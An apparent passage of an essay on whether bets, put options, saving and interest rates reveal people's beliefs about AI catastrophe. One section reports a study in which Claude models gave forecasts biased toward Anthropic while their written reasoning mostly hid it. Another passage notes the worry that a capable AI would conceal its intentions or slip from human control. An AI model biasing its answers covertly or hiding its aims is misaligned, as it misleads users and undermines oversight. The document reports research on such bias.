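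Colbourn looked for a way to secure the debt, which would solve the sceptic's problem. In replies to Grilo's readers, he said he could offer a house as collateral but had heard that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced. An escrow agent could hold the money until the deadline, but both sides would have to trust the agent. He also considered a smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out automatically, but it would have to hold far more than the debt in case the cryptocurrency's price crashed.

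Even perfect security would create a problem, which commenters on Grilo's post credited to Yudkowsky. To guarantee a payment of €20,000 in 3.67 years, at a 5% return, Colbourn would have to lock up about €16,700 at the start. In exchange, PauseAI would get €10,000. Counting that money, he would have €6,700 less to use before the deadline, and if the world ended he would never recover the locked money. A pessimist who was sure of doom would do better to give PauseAI €10,000 of their own.

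Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half his wealth for more than five years anyway, because he thought there was about a 50% chance that humanity would last that long. This reply works for him, because if he would have left the €16,700 untouched until 2028 anyway, he loses nothing by locking it up, even if the world ends. But the reply doesn't work for pessimists who are nearly certain of doom and would otherwise spend everything they have.

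A pessimist can also leave the debt unsecured and repay it out of later income or profits. Colbourn hoped that his start-up investments and cryptocurrency would more than double in value if people survived, so Grilo shares the risk that those assets don't. Securing the debt in full takes away the extra spending money that was supposed to reward the pessimist, but without security the sceptic has to rely on the character of someone who may expect never to repay.

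Grilo relied on Colbourn's character. He thought Colbourn's altruistic reason for betting made repayment more likely, and Colbourn said he valued his public reputation above the sums at stake. A commenter objected that someone who expects the world to end within four years would rationally spend the money and worry about their reputation only if they survived. Colbourn replied that he thought there was maybe a 60% chance the world was doomed, and that a willingness to use up shared resources for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo had also wondered whether Colbourn might withhold the money in 2028 to spend it on reducing AI risk. He decided that the world would probably look about as risky then as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to break his promise.

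### Whether a loan would be cheaper

Another commenter told Colbourn he had made a bad bet. He could have borrowed €10,000 to give to PauseAI and, even at a high interest rate, repaid about €15,000 after four years. He would repay neither the loan nor the bet if the world ended, and the loan would cost him €5,000 less than the bet if it survived. The loan is therefore better whether his p(doom) is 1% or 99%.

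A more basic objection is that the break-even formula assumes the pessimist values money at a fixed rate r, whereas someone who can borrow freely should already have borrowed until further debt was no longer worth it. Caplan has said that pessimists who took their own view seriously would be borrowing massively. Someone who has done so should accept a prepaid bet only when it is cheaper than the next available loan. Their p(doom) affects how much they borrow in total, but not whether they choose the bet or a bank loan.

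Colbourn replied that he couldn't borrow freely. He had no stable income, and a lender had already refused him a mortgage despite his assets. He could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15% over five years, and he could lose his collateral. At a steady 15% he would have owed about €16,700 after 3.67 years, less than the €20,000 due to Grilo before adjusting for inflation. But the crypto loan would have tied up his assets as collateral, while Grilo asked for no security, and unsecured credit normally costs more.

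Colbourn's bet may have made financial sense, because few loans were open to him. But this also makes the bet weaker evidence of his p(doom), since people who cannot get ordinary credit will pay high rates whatever they think about AI. Pessimists with good credit who refuse to repay double within four years show that they can borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

### Betting in order to be seen

Colbourn told Grilo's readers that his major motivation was signalling, by showing that he would stake money on his beliefs, and that he wanted sceptics to do the same. He would consider the bet a success if the publicity led even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. He wanted a large stake because Caplan's $100 bet already existed and another small one would attract less notice. He would have preferred to bet against an effective accelerationist ("e/acc"), someone who wants AI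 to develop as fast as possible.

One can add this motive to the formula. Suppose the publicity is worth a fraction b of the money the sceptic pays. The pessimist then receives (1 + b) for each £1, and the break-even probability becomes

p* = 1 − (1 + b) × (1 + r)^T / k

If the publicity had no value to Colbourn and r is 5%, the 2024 bet's break-even point, p*, is 40%. If he valued the publicity at €5,000, b would be 0.5 and p* would fall to about 10%. At €6,700, p* would be zero. An observer can't see how much he valued the publicity, so the bet could fit almost any p(doom). A commenter on Grilo's post similarly complained that bets in general become less informative when people accept a financial loss to promote a cause and present the bet as a statement of what they believe.

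Another reason Colbourn wanted the money early was that he thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If he would still think so assuming humanity survives until then, £1 now is worth at least £1.90 later to him, and his break-even point is at most 5%.

The bet still has some value as evidence, because both motives depend partly on what Colbourn believes. People seldom pay to warn others about a danger they think is imaginary, and giving to PauseAI is urgent only if the danger is serious and near. The bet is decent evidence that he is worried about AI in the next few years, though it does little to show that his p(doom) is 50% rather than 15%.

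How well such a bet exposes insincerity depends on how much a liar would expect to lose. Imagine a pessimist who publicly puts the risk at 50% but privately believes it is 2%, and who discounts future money at 2% a year. By the deadline, this person would expect to lose about $67 in the 2017 bet (roughly $5 a year), about $220 in the 2026 bet and about €8,800 in the 2024 bet. A public figure might easily pay either of the two smaller amounts to look consistent, but fewer people would give up €8,800. Colbourn had offered to bet as much as $250,000, and an insincere person would expect to lose over $220,000 on a bet that size. As with a direct bet, even the largest of these stakes can't expose self-deception.

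Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He had therefore asked, as a joke, to bet that AI would destroy the world, so that Caplan's winning streak would save it. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. Commentators who cite the bet as proof of his convictions, or its small size as proof that he has none, overlook this disclaimer.

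Sceptics can also bet for show. Caplan is known for his public record of bets, none of which he has lost. A bet on extinction cannot spoil that record, because nobody would be alive to note the loss. If he wins, he gets the money and can announce another victory.

### Recasting the bet as a gift

In March 2025 Colbourn tried a different kind of agreement, partly to deal with the problem of enforcement. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes the agreement, in which bruce, a forum user, gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. Separately, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than one billion biological humans are alive at the time.

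The deed describes the bet as a donation and a conditional promise of gifts. bruce published the template because doubts about enforceability seemed to be holding back similar arrangements, but warned that it did not guarantee enforceability. The deed splits the repayment in two, so the sceptic has less money at risk for the full period and finds out after 16 months whether the pessimist keeps his word.

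Colbourn promised one and a half times the donation instead of double, but he has to pay sooner, so the two instalments together still amount to a real interest rate of about 21% a year, as in the 2024 bet. If his r is 5% and the danger is the same every year, he breaks even at a risk of about 13% a year, or roughly one in three by January 2028.

The earlier bets cancelled the pessimist's debt only if everybody died, or at least everybody in Colbourn's family, whereas under the deed a catastrophe that left 900 million survivors would also cancel it. This brings the agreement closer to what many people mean by p(doom). But money might still be worth something to those survivors, so the deed also brings back some of the uncertainty about money's value that affects direct bets on milder catastrophes.

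bruce suggested that future agreements could fix the repayment in units of a share index instead of cash. This would separate the bet from the loan more cleanly. If a pessimist who would otherwise hold the index receives one unit now and owes m units later, the break-even probability is simply 1 − 1/m, and nobody has to guess what shares will return. A promise of 1.25 units would break even at 20%. The pessimist would still need to be solvent at the deadline, and would still have any other motives they brought to the bet.

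One reader offered to make the same arrangement for half the amount. He saw it more as a trade between donors than as a wager. He liked the idea of making doom even slightly less likely while his chosen charity earned more than the market would pay. He could have made that trade even if he and Colbourn had agreed exactly about the risk.

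## Bets on events that can be observed before any catastrophe

Prepaid bets are hard to interpret because each one is also a loan. A proxy bet avoids the loan because the loser pays only once the result is known. The two sides bet on a question that bears on the risk, such as whether economic growth will become very fast, and that both expect to be settled while they are still alive, so the winner can still spend the money.

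The drawback is that the bet is no longer about doom. The standard rule for splitting a probability into cases shows what has dropped out:

P(doom) = P(doom | event) × P(event) + P(doom | no event) × P(no event)

The vertical bar means "given". A bet on the event tests P(event) but not the two conditional probabilities, and the claim that the event is dangerous depends entirely on those two.

This example uses three imaginary people. The event is a year of explosive growth by the end of 2033, and doom means human extinction caused by AI by 2050.

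| | Chance of explosive growth | Risk of doom with it | Risk of doom without it | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| Sceptic who expects a boom | 40% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Sceptic who doubts the boom | 5% | 50% | 1% | 3.5% |

The pessimist and the first sceptic would take the same side of a bet on growth, although the pessimist's p(doom) is more than 30 times the sceptic's. The second sceptic would bet against the pessimist, even though they agree about how dangerous a boom would be. If the boom came, the second sceptic should raise their p(doom) from 3.5% to 50%, while the first should barely change theirs. A proxy bet therefore reveals more if the parties also write down beforehand how each result would change their p(doom).

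Some people bet on explosive growth out of optimism. Caplan's post *Explosive Growth Bet* describes Matthew Barnett as so optimistic about AI that he predicts a massive increase in world output. Barnett had already bet Ted Sanders that, in some year before 2043, world output or energy use would exceed its previous peak by 30%.

### The growth bet of August 2026

In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll proposed a bet in a post on X and found takers within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US real GDP per capita would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not, with Ho putting up $200,000 of that.

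At those odds, both sides break even if the probability is 60/300, or 20%. This is the bet's implied probability, but none of the five has to believe it. If a dollar is worth the same to them whether they win or lose, accepting the bet shows only that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below.

Growth counts only if it lifts output per person 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier. Suppose output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a slump and returned to 100 within a year. That would be growth of 17.6%, but it wouldn't win the bet. Another clause limits "per capita" to humans. Without it, output per person would drop if official statistics ever counted AI systems as part of the population, and the fast-growth side could lose during a boom.

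The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, and otherwise in early 2034. The sums rise with consumer prices. The bet is, in the document's words, an "honor commitment backed by reputation" with no escrow, so the winners have to trust the losers for up to seven and a half years.

State-dependent utility still matters, in a milder form. Let m be the value of a dollar in a boom divided by its value without one. The fast-growth side breaks even at

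p = 1 / (1 + 4m)

If a boom makes everyone so rich that a dollar is worth half as much, p is 33%. If it takes away the bettor's job and makes a dollar worth twice as much, p is 11%. Widespread job losses are conceivable during a boom, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model a scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. MacAskill's case is different because if he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to human survival. MacAskill may well think such a charity would need the money most during a boom.

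The bet is good evidence that the parties are sincere about growth. Someone who staked $25,000 against $100,000 while privately putting their chance of winning at 2% would expect to lose $22,500. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), by a writer known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", takes the view that neither side was bluffing and would side with Moll.

The bet on GDP growth is much weaker evidence about AI risk, because the two sides disagree mainly about economics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that it will show up in GDP so soon. They argue that this would require firms to automate work across the whole economy quickly, people to keep spending on what AI produces, and automated research to speed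 up technology enormously. It would also require that AI cause no cyber incidents that destroy economic value, so serious damage from AI before 2034 could make the fast-growth side lose the bet.

Moll and Imas also ask why so many AI insiders expect double-digit growth. Their main explanation is that insiders make an honest error by extrapolating from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. They list motivated reasoning as another possibility. The bet can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither could a bet on extinction.

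### Feast or famine

A bet on growth alone misses futures in which AI wrecks the economy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted a bet that covered both rapid growth and collapse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These stakes imply a one-in-six chance that Karnofsky wins. Quadrupling output in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, which is a lower threshold than Moll's, but the growth has to last much longer.

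Official figures might miss production by AI systems that belong to no country, such as systems in outer space, so Caplan will decide what counts. He admits that this makes him the judge of his own bet.

The wider bet captures more of what worries pessimists, but its result would be weaker evidence about which of them was right. Karnofsky told Caplan he was undecided whether the changes would be dramatically good or dramatically bad, and he collects either way. In practice, the bet still doesn't cover extinction, because if either man dies before it is settled, the stakes are void and a backup judge only names the official winner. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people might not count either, since it could leave output well above half its 2024 level.

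### The Olympiad disagreement

Proxy bets on AI's abilities settle sooner. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had long argued about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden leaps. They looked for a question on which their views implied different probabilities and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In early 2022 Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Forecasters in a tournament that year also thought it unlikely. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

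Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted their views equally should have made a small shift, to odds of about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Both men were worried about AI catastrophe, so the result didn't support pessimists over sceptics. But Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very abrupt AI takeoff from about 30% to about 50%. In most proxy bets, the bettors don't say how the result would change their views on the larger question.

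Five independent results that each favoured the same side by two to one would together favour that side by 32 to one. AI progress can provide such a series of results, unlike extinction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Caplan, despite his unbeaten betting record, wrote that he would probably lose an earlier AI bet with Barnett.

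These results are evidence against the charge that insiders' forecasts of fast progress were mere hype, but they don't show that fast progress is dangerous. The pessimist and the first sceptic in the example above would both have done well on all of these questions.

### Betting on protective policy

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2026 that pessimists bet on governments restricting AI. His examples included a US moratorium on new data centres before 2030 and a US-China agreement on the most advanced AI. If such measures make survival more likely, pessimists who bet on them win money when they can expect to live long enough to use it, and lose mostly when the money would soon have been useless anyway.

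Suppose a pessimist thinks a safety law has a 10% chance of passing, and that humanity has a 90% chance of survival with the law and a 50% chance without it. They plan to spend their savings after the danger has passed. A pound in the bank then has a 54% chance of being useful to them (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5), while a ticket that pays £1 if the law passes has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9). They should therefore pay up to 9/54 of a pound for the ticket, or about 17p. A sceptic who also gives the law a 10% chance but sees no danger values the ticket at 10p, so the two can trade even though they agree on the law's chances.

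In this bet, unlike the growth bet, the link between event and catastrophe affects the price. But an observer can't infer that link from the price, because someone who sees no danger and gives the law a 17% chance would pay the same 17p. If many pessimists bought tickets for Lermen's reason, the market price would also stop being a good estimate of the law's chance of passing.

One commenter replied to Lermen that the value of money may rise and then fall as policy improves. If no useful law comes close to passing, doom is likely and money can do little. If decent laws pass or narrowly fail, there is more work to do and money is worth most. If excellent laws pass, the danger is over and donations to AI safety can achieve little more. Lermen had mainly been thinking of money for personal spending, which keeps its value in a safe world. Another commenter pointed out that this value could fall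 too, if a well-behaved superintelligent AI made almost everything plentiful.

A pessimist who can't tell where a particular law falls on this curve doesn't know which side of the bet to take, so declining it isn't a sign of insincerity. The bet also gives someone who stakes $100 on a moratorium an added financial reason to campaign for it, and gives whoever takes the other side a reason to block it.

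### Smaller harms as a guide to larger ones

Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses of life or money, which people can observe. Such losses would also suit proxy bets. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

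A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also count as such an event, so the "no event" term in the formula is zero. Dividing the experts' 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 by the 62% for the smaller event gives a probability of about 3% that the catastrophe happens if the smaller event does. This is rough, because medians from separate questions need not fit together. A pessimist who put the catastrophe at 50% could accept the same 62% for the smaller event, which would make the conditional probability 81%. The pessimist and the experts would then have no disagreement about the smaller event to bet on.

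The definition of a smaller harm also matters. According to *probability of ai caused disaster*, one question on the prediction market Manifold counts any incident in which AI directly causes $1 billion of damage, with each death counted as $10 million. An AI-caused cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count there but not in the institute's survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) tracks harms of many sizes every week, using AI models as forecasters. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the published figure is the median of four models. A harm can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage, with 100,000 deaths counted the same as $220 billion in damages. In the launch forecasts of 10 September 2026, the institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe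 that kills at least 10% of people at 0.01% within a year and 0.47% by the end of 2030. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median was then 6%, but Harford's October column gave it as under 5%, so anyone quoting these forecasts should give the date.

AIRO also tests the link that bets leave out, between an observable result and the risk of catastrophe. Each model forecast how capable the best AI system would be in March 2027, as measured by an index of test results. When each model then assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

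### Whether AI forecasters are neutral

AI forecasts might give both camps a fair yardstick, since an AI model has no financial or social stake in the answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. However, they did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and the best human and AI forecasters alike keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. Both weaknesses matter for forecasts of p(doom), which depend on conditional reasoning and the speed of AI progress.

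The models' forecasts aren't independent of the human debate either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of AI researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they learned from much the same writing, including published surveys of experts. They referred to surveys, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, but Kauk could not tell whether they understood the risk better.

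*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the pattern of bias in language models' forecasts and the pattern among human forecasters before ChatGPT was released. A person who checks a biased estimate against a model may therefore mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

An AI model's forecasts can also favour the company that made it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, although the name should hardly matter. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In a second test, the user asked whether any company would reach artificial general intelligence with language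 models, and an AI company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet. Claude's answers again favoured Anthropic, and the models' written reasoning mostly did not reveal the bias.

An estimate based on evidence would not have changed, because only the interest at stake differed. Researchers can run this test on a model by changing one word and asking again, which they can't do with a person. This matters for AIRO because all four models in its launch forecasts came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Betley and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe, so nobody knows whether a similar bias would push those forecasts up or down.

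The wording of a question can also move a model's estimate. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. For 14 models the total was too high, by 4 to 17 points on average, and for two Anthropic models it was 5 and 8 points too low. Cho and Koshiyama call the first group optimistic and the second pessimistic. But their score is the total minus 100, which would be the same if the answers for success and failure were swapped, so it measures inconsistency and can't show which way a model leans. An error of even 4 points would be larger than most of the catastrophe forecasts that AIRO publishes, so it would be worth asking its models for the probability of no catastrophe as well.

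## Short selling, saving and interest rates as implied bets

People implicitly bet on the future whenever they invest, save or borrow. Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has argued since 2023 that people who fear an AI catastrophe should be "short the market", meaning they should hold investments that gain when share prices fall. Few of them are, and he takes this as a sign that they don't really expect disaster.

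Cowen renewed the challenge in August 2026 with a specific trade, the out-of-the-money put. A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a set price (the strike price) until a set date. It is out of the money when the strike price is below the asset's current price. Such a put is cheap because it pays only after a large fall, and its owner can't lose more than they paid for it. A short seller, by contrast, borrows shares, sells them and must buy them back later, so a boom could ruin them.

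In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen suggested that worriers spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these puts and keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments. He argued that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios would cause great alarm well before everyone dies, and that the puts would pay off then. He suspected that worriers don't buy them because they sense, deep down, that AI won't turn out so badly.

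### When a put pays

Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year put option on it with a strike price of 70 costs £1 (the prices are invented). If the index falls to 40, the option's owner can buy at £40 and sell at £70, collecting £30.

| What happens during the year | Index | Result of the put | Value of money to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 140 | Lose £1 | Low, because they are already richer |
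| Ordinary year | 105 | Lose £1 | Normal |
| AI companies disappoint and shares crash | 40 | Gain £29 | High |
| AI disaster that frightens investors months ahead | 40 | Gain £29 | High, while there is time to spend it |
| Boom, then sudden extinction | 140 | Lose £1 | None after the end |
| AI disaster some years after the put expires | 105 | Lose £1, and again each year | Normal until then |

A put buyer profits only in the two crashes, one of which has nothing to do with catastrophe. Investors bought puts to protect their gains during the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*. Someone who saw only their portfolios could not tell these investors from pessimists.

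At these prices the put breaks even if the chance of a crash within the year is one in 30, or 3.3%. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 2.5% chance of a crash for ordinary reasons, a little below 3.3% because sellers of puts want a profit for taking the risk. Let h be the pessimist's probability of an AI catastrophe in any one year, and v the share of catastrophes in which shares would crash early enough for the put to pay. The put is worth buying if

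2.5% + h × v > 3.3%

If a pessimist puts the risk of extinction by 2040 at 20%, spread evenly over the years, h is about 1.6%. They should buy the put if they think more than about half of catastrophes would start with a crash. If they put the risk at 50%, h is about 4.8%, and that share, v, only has to exceed 17%. If they put it at 10%, h is about 0.75%, and the put is a bad purchase even if every catastrophe would crash the market first.

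Cowen in effect argues that v is close to one. Someone who refuses the put may have a low p(doom) or may think that catastrophe would come without a crash, and their refusal doesn't show which. Their attitude to risk also matters. If a pound is worth twice as much to them after a crash, the put breaks even at a 1.7% chance of a crash, and they should buy it for the ordinary risk alone, even if they think AI is harmless.

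### A boom on the way to disaster

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously. Chivers also sees a smaller risk that it kills everyone. He concluded that short positions would be terrible if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died.

Cowen is right that expecting a boom is no reason to go without a put. Most homeowners expect no fire and still buy insurance, and a person with £100,000 in shares who spends £1,000 on puts would still do well in a boom. The stronger part of Chivers' reply is that it describes nothing between the boom and a sudden end, which makes v low. If he is right about that, the put would not protect him from the outcome he fears.

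Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety mostly advise him to bet on rising prices. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off. Some recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off only if prices rise a long way. These people think that AI will transform the economy and that this carries some risk of extinction, but only the first belief matters much to an investor. Yglesias argues that, for investment purposes, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing that their position isn't easier to tell apart from AI optimism.

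Cowen had already discounted such evidence. He argued that people who are completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return from owning shares, so only their short positions reveal what they believe. His argument applies well to someone who owns an index fund, but less well to someone who buys out-of-the-money calls, which expire worthless unless the market rises sharply. Even those calls, like the growth bet of August 2026, show only that the buyer expects a boom.

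### Catastrophes that no crash announces

Timing is a further difficulty. A pessimist who spent $5,000 a year on puts until 2040 would spend about $70,000, and would get nothing back if the danger arrived during a long boom. Cowen would call that the price of insurance. The podcaster Rob Wiblin has also objected that worriers don't know which shares would fall. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that if they can't tell, the risk can't be all that systemic. A put on a whole index does avoid having to choose, but a danger to all of humanity need not lower share prices. Companies might earn record profits from AI systems that people were gradually losing the ability to control.

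Many pessimists have told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a sufficiently capable AI would hide its intentions. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they are then predicting that their own ideas will not spread. He asked why they are already so sure if years of further evidence and argument won't persuade even a few more investors.

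This is a good reply to somebody who claims that the evidence for doom is already overwhelming. It proves less about the market, because new believers would have to sell many shares before an index fell by more than 30%, and they might not sell at all. After Hubinger's warning of September 2026, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts how investors had taken it. One at the ratings agency S&P said investors don't ask whether a company will end civilisation. Another, at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought such warnings might even help AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. These are a few opinions from a single week, but the analysts describe an alarming idea spreading without a fall in share prices, which Cowen assumes is unlikely.

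Yudkowsky has explained why investors might never act on the danger. Traders usually act ahead of events because they expect others to agree later about what happened, and they profit when prices catch up. If AI kills everyone, that agreement never comes. A professional trader who bet on extinction would be fired if it didn't happen and would die before collecting a bonus if it did. So even traders who privately expected extinction would have little reason to move prices before it happened.

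Yudkowsky contrasted this with Covid. Wei Dai, a computer engineer from the same online circles, reported large profits from puts he bought early in the pandemic, when he expected other people to notice the danger soon. Since at least one person in those circles bought puts when he expected prices to fall soon enough for them to pay off, a refusal to buy them now may reflect a belief that an AI disaster would unfold differently. But the example also supports Cowen's advice for pessimists who expect visible disasters first, such as AI-assisted attacks or a war over AI. Someone who describes such disasters in public but owns no financial protection against them needs to explain why.

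Cowen adds that a put bought out of savings costs its owner nothing if the world ends suddenly, because they would have died without spending the money. Only people who survive without a crash bear the cost, and in a boom they can easily afford it. This answers the objection that sudden extinction makes the puts pointless, but it isn't a positive reason to buy them. A pessimist might prefer to spend the money on a holiday or on AI safety research.

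### Saving for a retirement that may not come

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was about a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within ten years or so. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for his children's education and his own retirement. The professor avoided answering, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

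One common answer is that people should plan for the futures in which they survive, since their savings make no difference in the others. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recommends saving, building a career and having children because these keep their value in many possible futures. Someone who runs up large debts is soon in trouble if the world carries on as normal. This advice explains why a pessimist should save something, but not why they should save as much as everybody else, because a smaller chance of reaching retirement is a reason to spend more now.

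*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes saving in proportion to the probability that transformative AI (AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution) will not arrive before retirement. Someone who puts that probability at 60% would save 60% of what they would otherwise have saved.

A small model gives a milder answer for extinction alone. Suppose someone divides a sum W between working life and retirement, earns no interest, and gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of their spending in either period. If p is their probability of extinction before they retire, they choose savings S to maximise

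log(W − S) + (1 − p) × log(S)

and the best choice is S = W × (1 − p) / (2 − p). With no risk they save half of W. The table compares the two approaches for someone whose only reason to change their saving is the risk of extinction.

| Probability of extinction before retirement | Savings under the simple rule | Savings in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% of normal | 95% of normal |
| 50% | 50% of normal | 67% of normal |
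| 99% | 1% of normal | 2% of normal |

Bloom's question is therefore a good one to ask the professor. If he really believes the 99% figure and understands what it means for him, he should have almost stopped saving for old age, unless he still saves out of habit or through his employer's pension scheme. Asking the same question of a pessimist who puts the risk at 10% reveals very little, because they should save about 5% less than normal, and people of the same age and income differ in their saving by far more than that.

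Evidence from other dangers suggests that fear of death changes people's plans. In an essay on AI and interest rates first posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite a few papers that found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less during the Cold War. The economist Joel Slemrod studied this question, partly with the political scientist Bruce Russett. Chow and his co-authors think the papers have severe limitations as a guide to extinction risk. One difficulty is that people who fear war may also differ from others in ways that affect saving, such as income or patience.

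They put more weight on studies of individual lifespans. After a new AIDS therapy lengthened life expectancy in Malawi, people in places where it became available saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these carriers had a laboratory result about themselves, while a pessimist about AI has an argument that most of their friends reject, and will change their plans less if they give those friends' views some weight.

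A pessimist may also save normally to be taken seriously. A campaigner who emptied their pension and told a government minister about it would show conviction, but the minister might well stop listening.

Borrowing follows the same logic in reverse. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct within a year and otherwise expects an unchanged income. If this person borrows $10 at a real interest rate of zero, they expect to repay only $5 on average, and they should keep borrowing until the rate reaches 100%. Caplan similarly said that serious pessimists would be borrowing massively. Yudkowsky's objection about the market does not apply here, since the borrower gains even if nobody else comes to fear AI. In practice, though, lenders rarely give large, unsecured loans that fall due decades later, as Colbourn's difficulties showed. Someone with a high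 p(doom) and a deadline 20 years away may find no loan that suits their beliefs.

### The same standard for sceptics

We can also check whether sceptics invest in line with their beliefs about the economy. A sceptic who thinks AI is a bubble should own puts on AI companies, or at least avoid their shares, which make up a large part of many index funds. If they keep an ordinary index fund in their pension, Cowen's reasoning suggests that they don't really expect the bubble to burst.

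Other sceptics expect AI to make almost everyone rich at little risk. They have as much reason as pessimists to save less, because they expect to need their savings less. The retirement rule applies equally to good and bad transformations. An AI executive who predicts abundance within ten years and pays the maximum into a pension is in the same position as Bloom's professor. These sceptics could also sell out-of-the-money puts, taking the £1 in the example above and accepting a £30 loss if the market crashes, since they think an AI disaster adds nothing to the risk of a crash.

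Only a sceptic who expects neither a boom nor a bust can pass these tests without doing anything, because an ordinary pension and index fund already suit that forecast. Their finances are therefore poor evidence of good faith, since they would probably own the same fund if they had never thought about AI, or if they had talked themselves out of worrying about it.

### How fear of extinction would raise interest rates

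If many people expected extinction or great wealth, their combined saving and borrowing would change interest rates. Economists describe the connection with a version of the Ramsey rule, named after the same Frank Ramsey who proposed measuring beliefs by bets:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the market real interest rate. ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer enjoyment this year to the same enjoyment next year. δ is the probability that humanity dies out in a given year. g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra pound half as much. Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ, but separating them makes it easier to see how fear of extinction would affect r.

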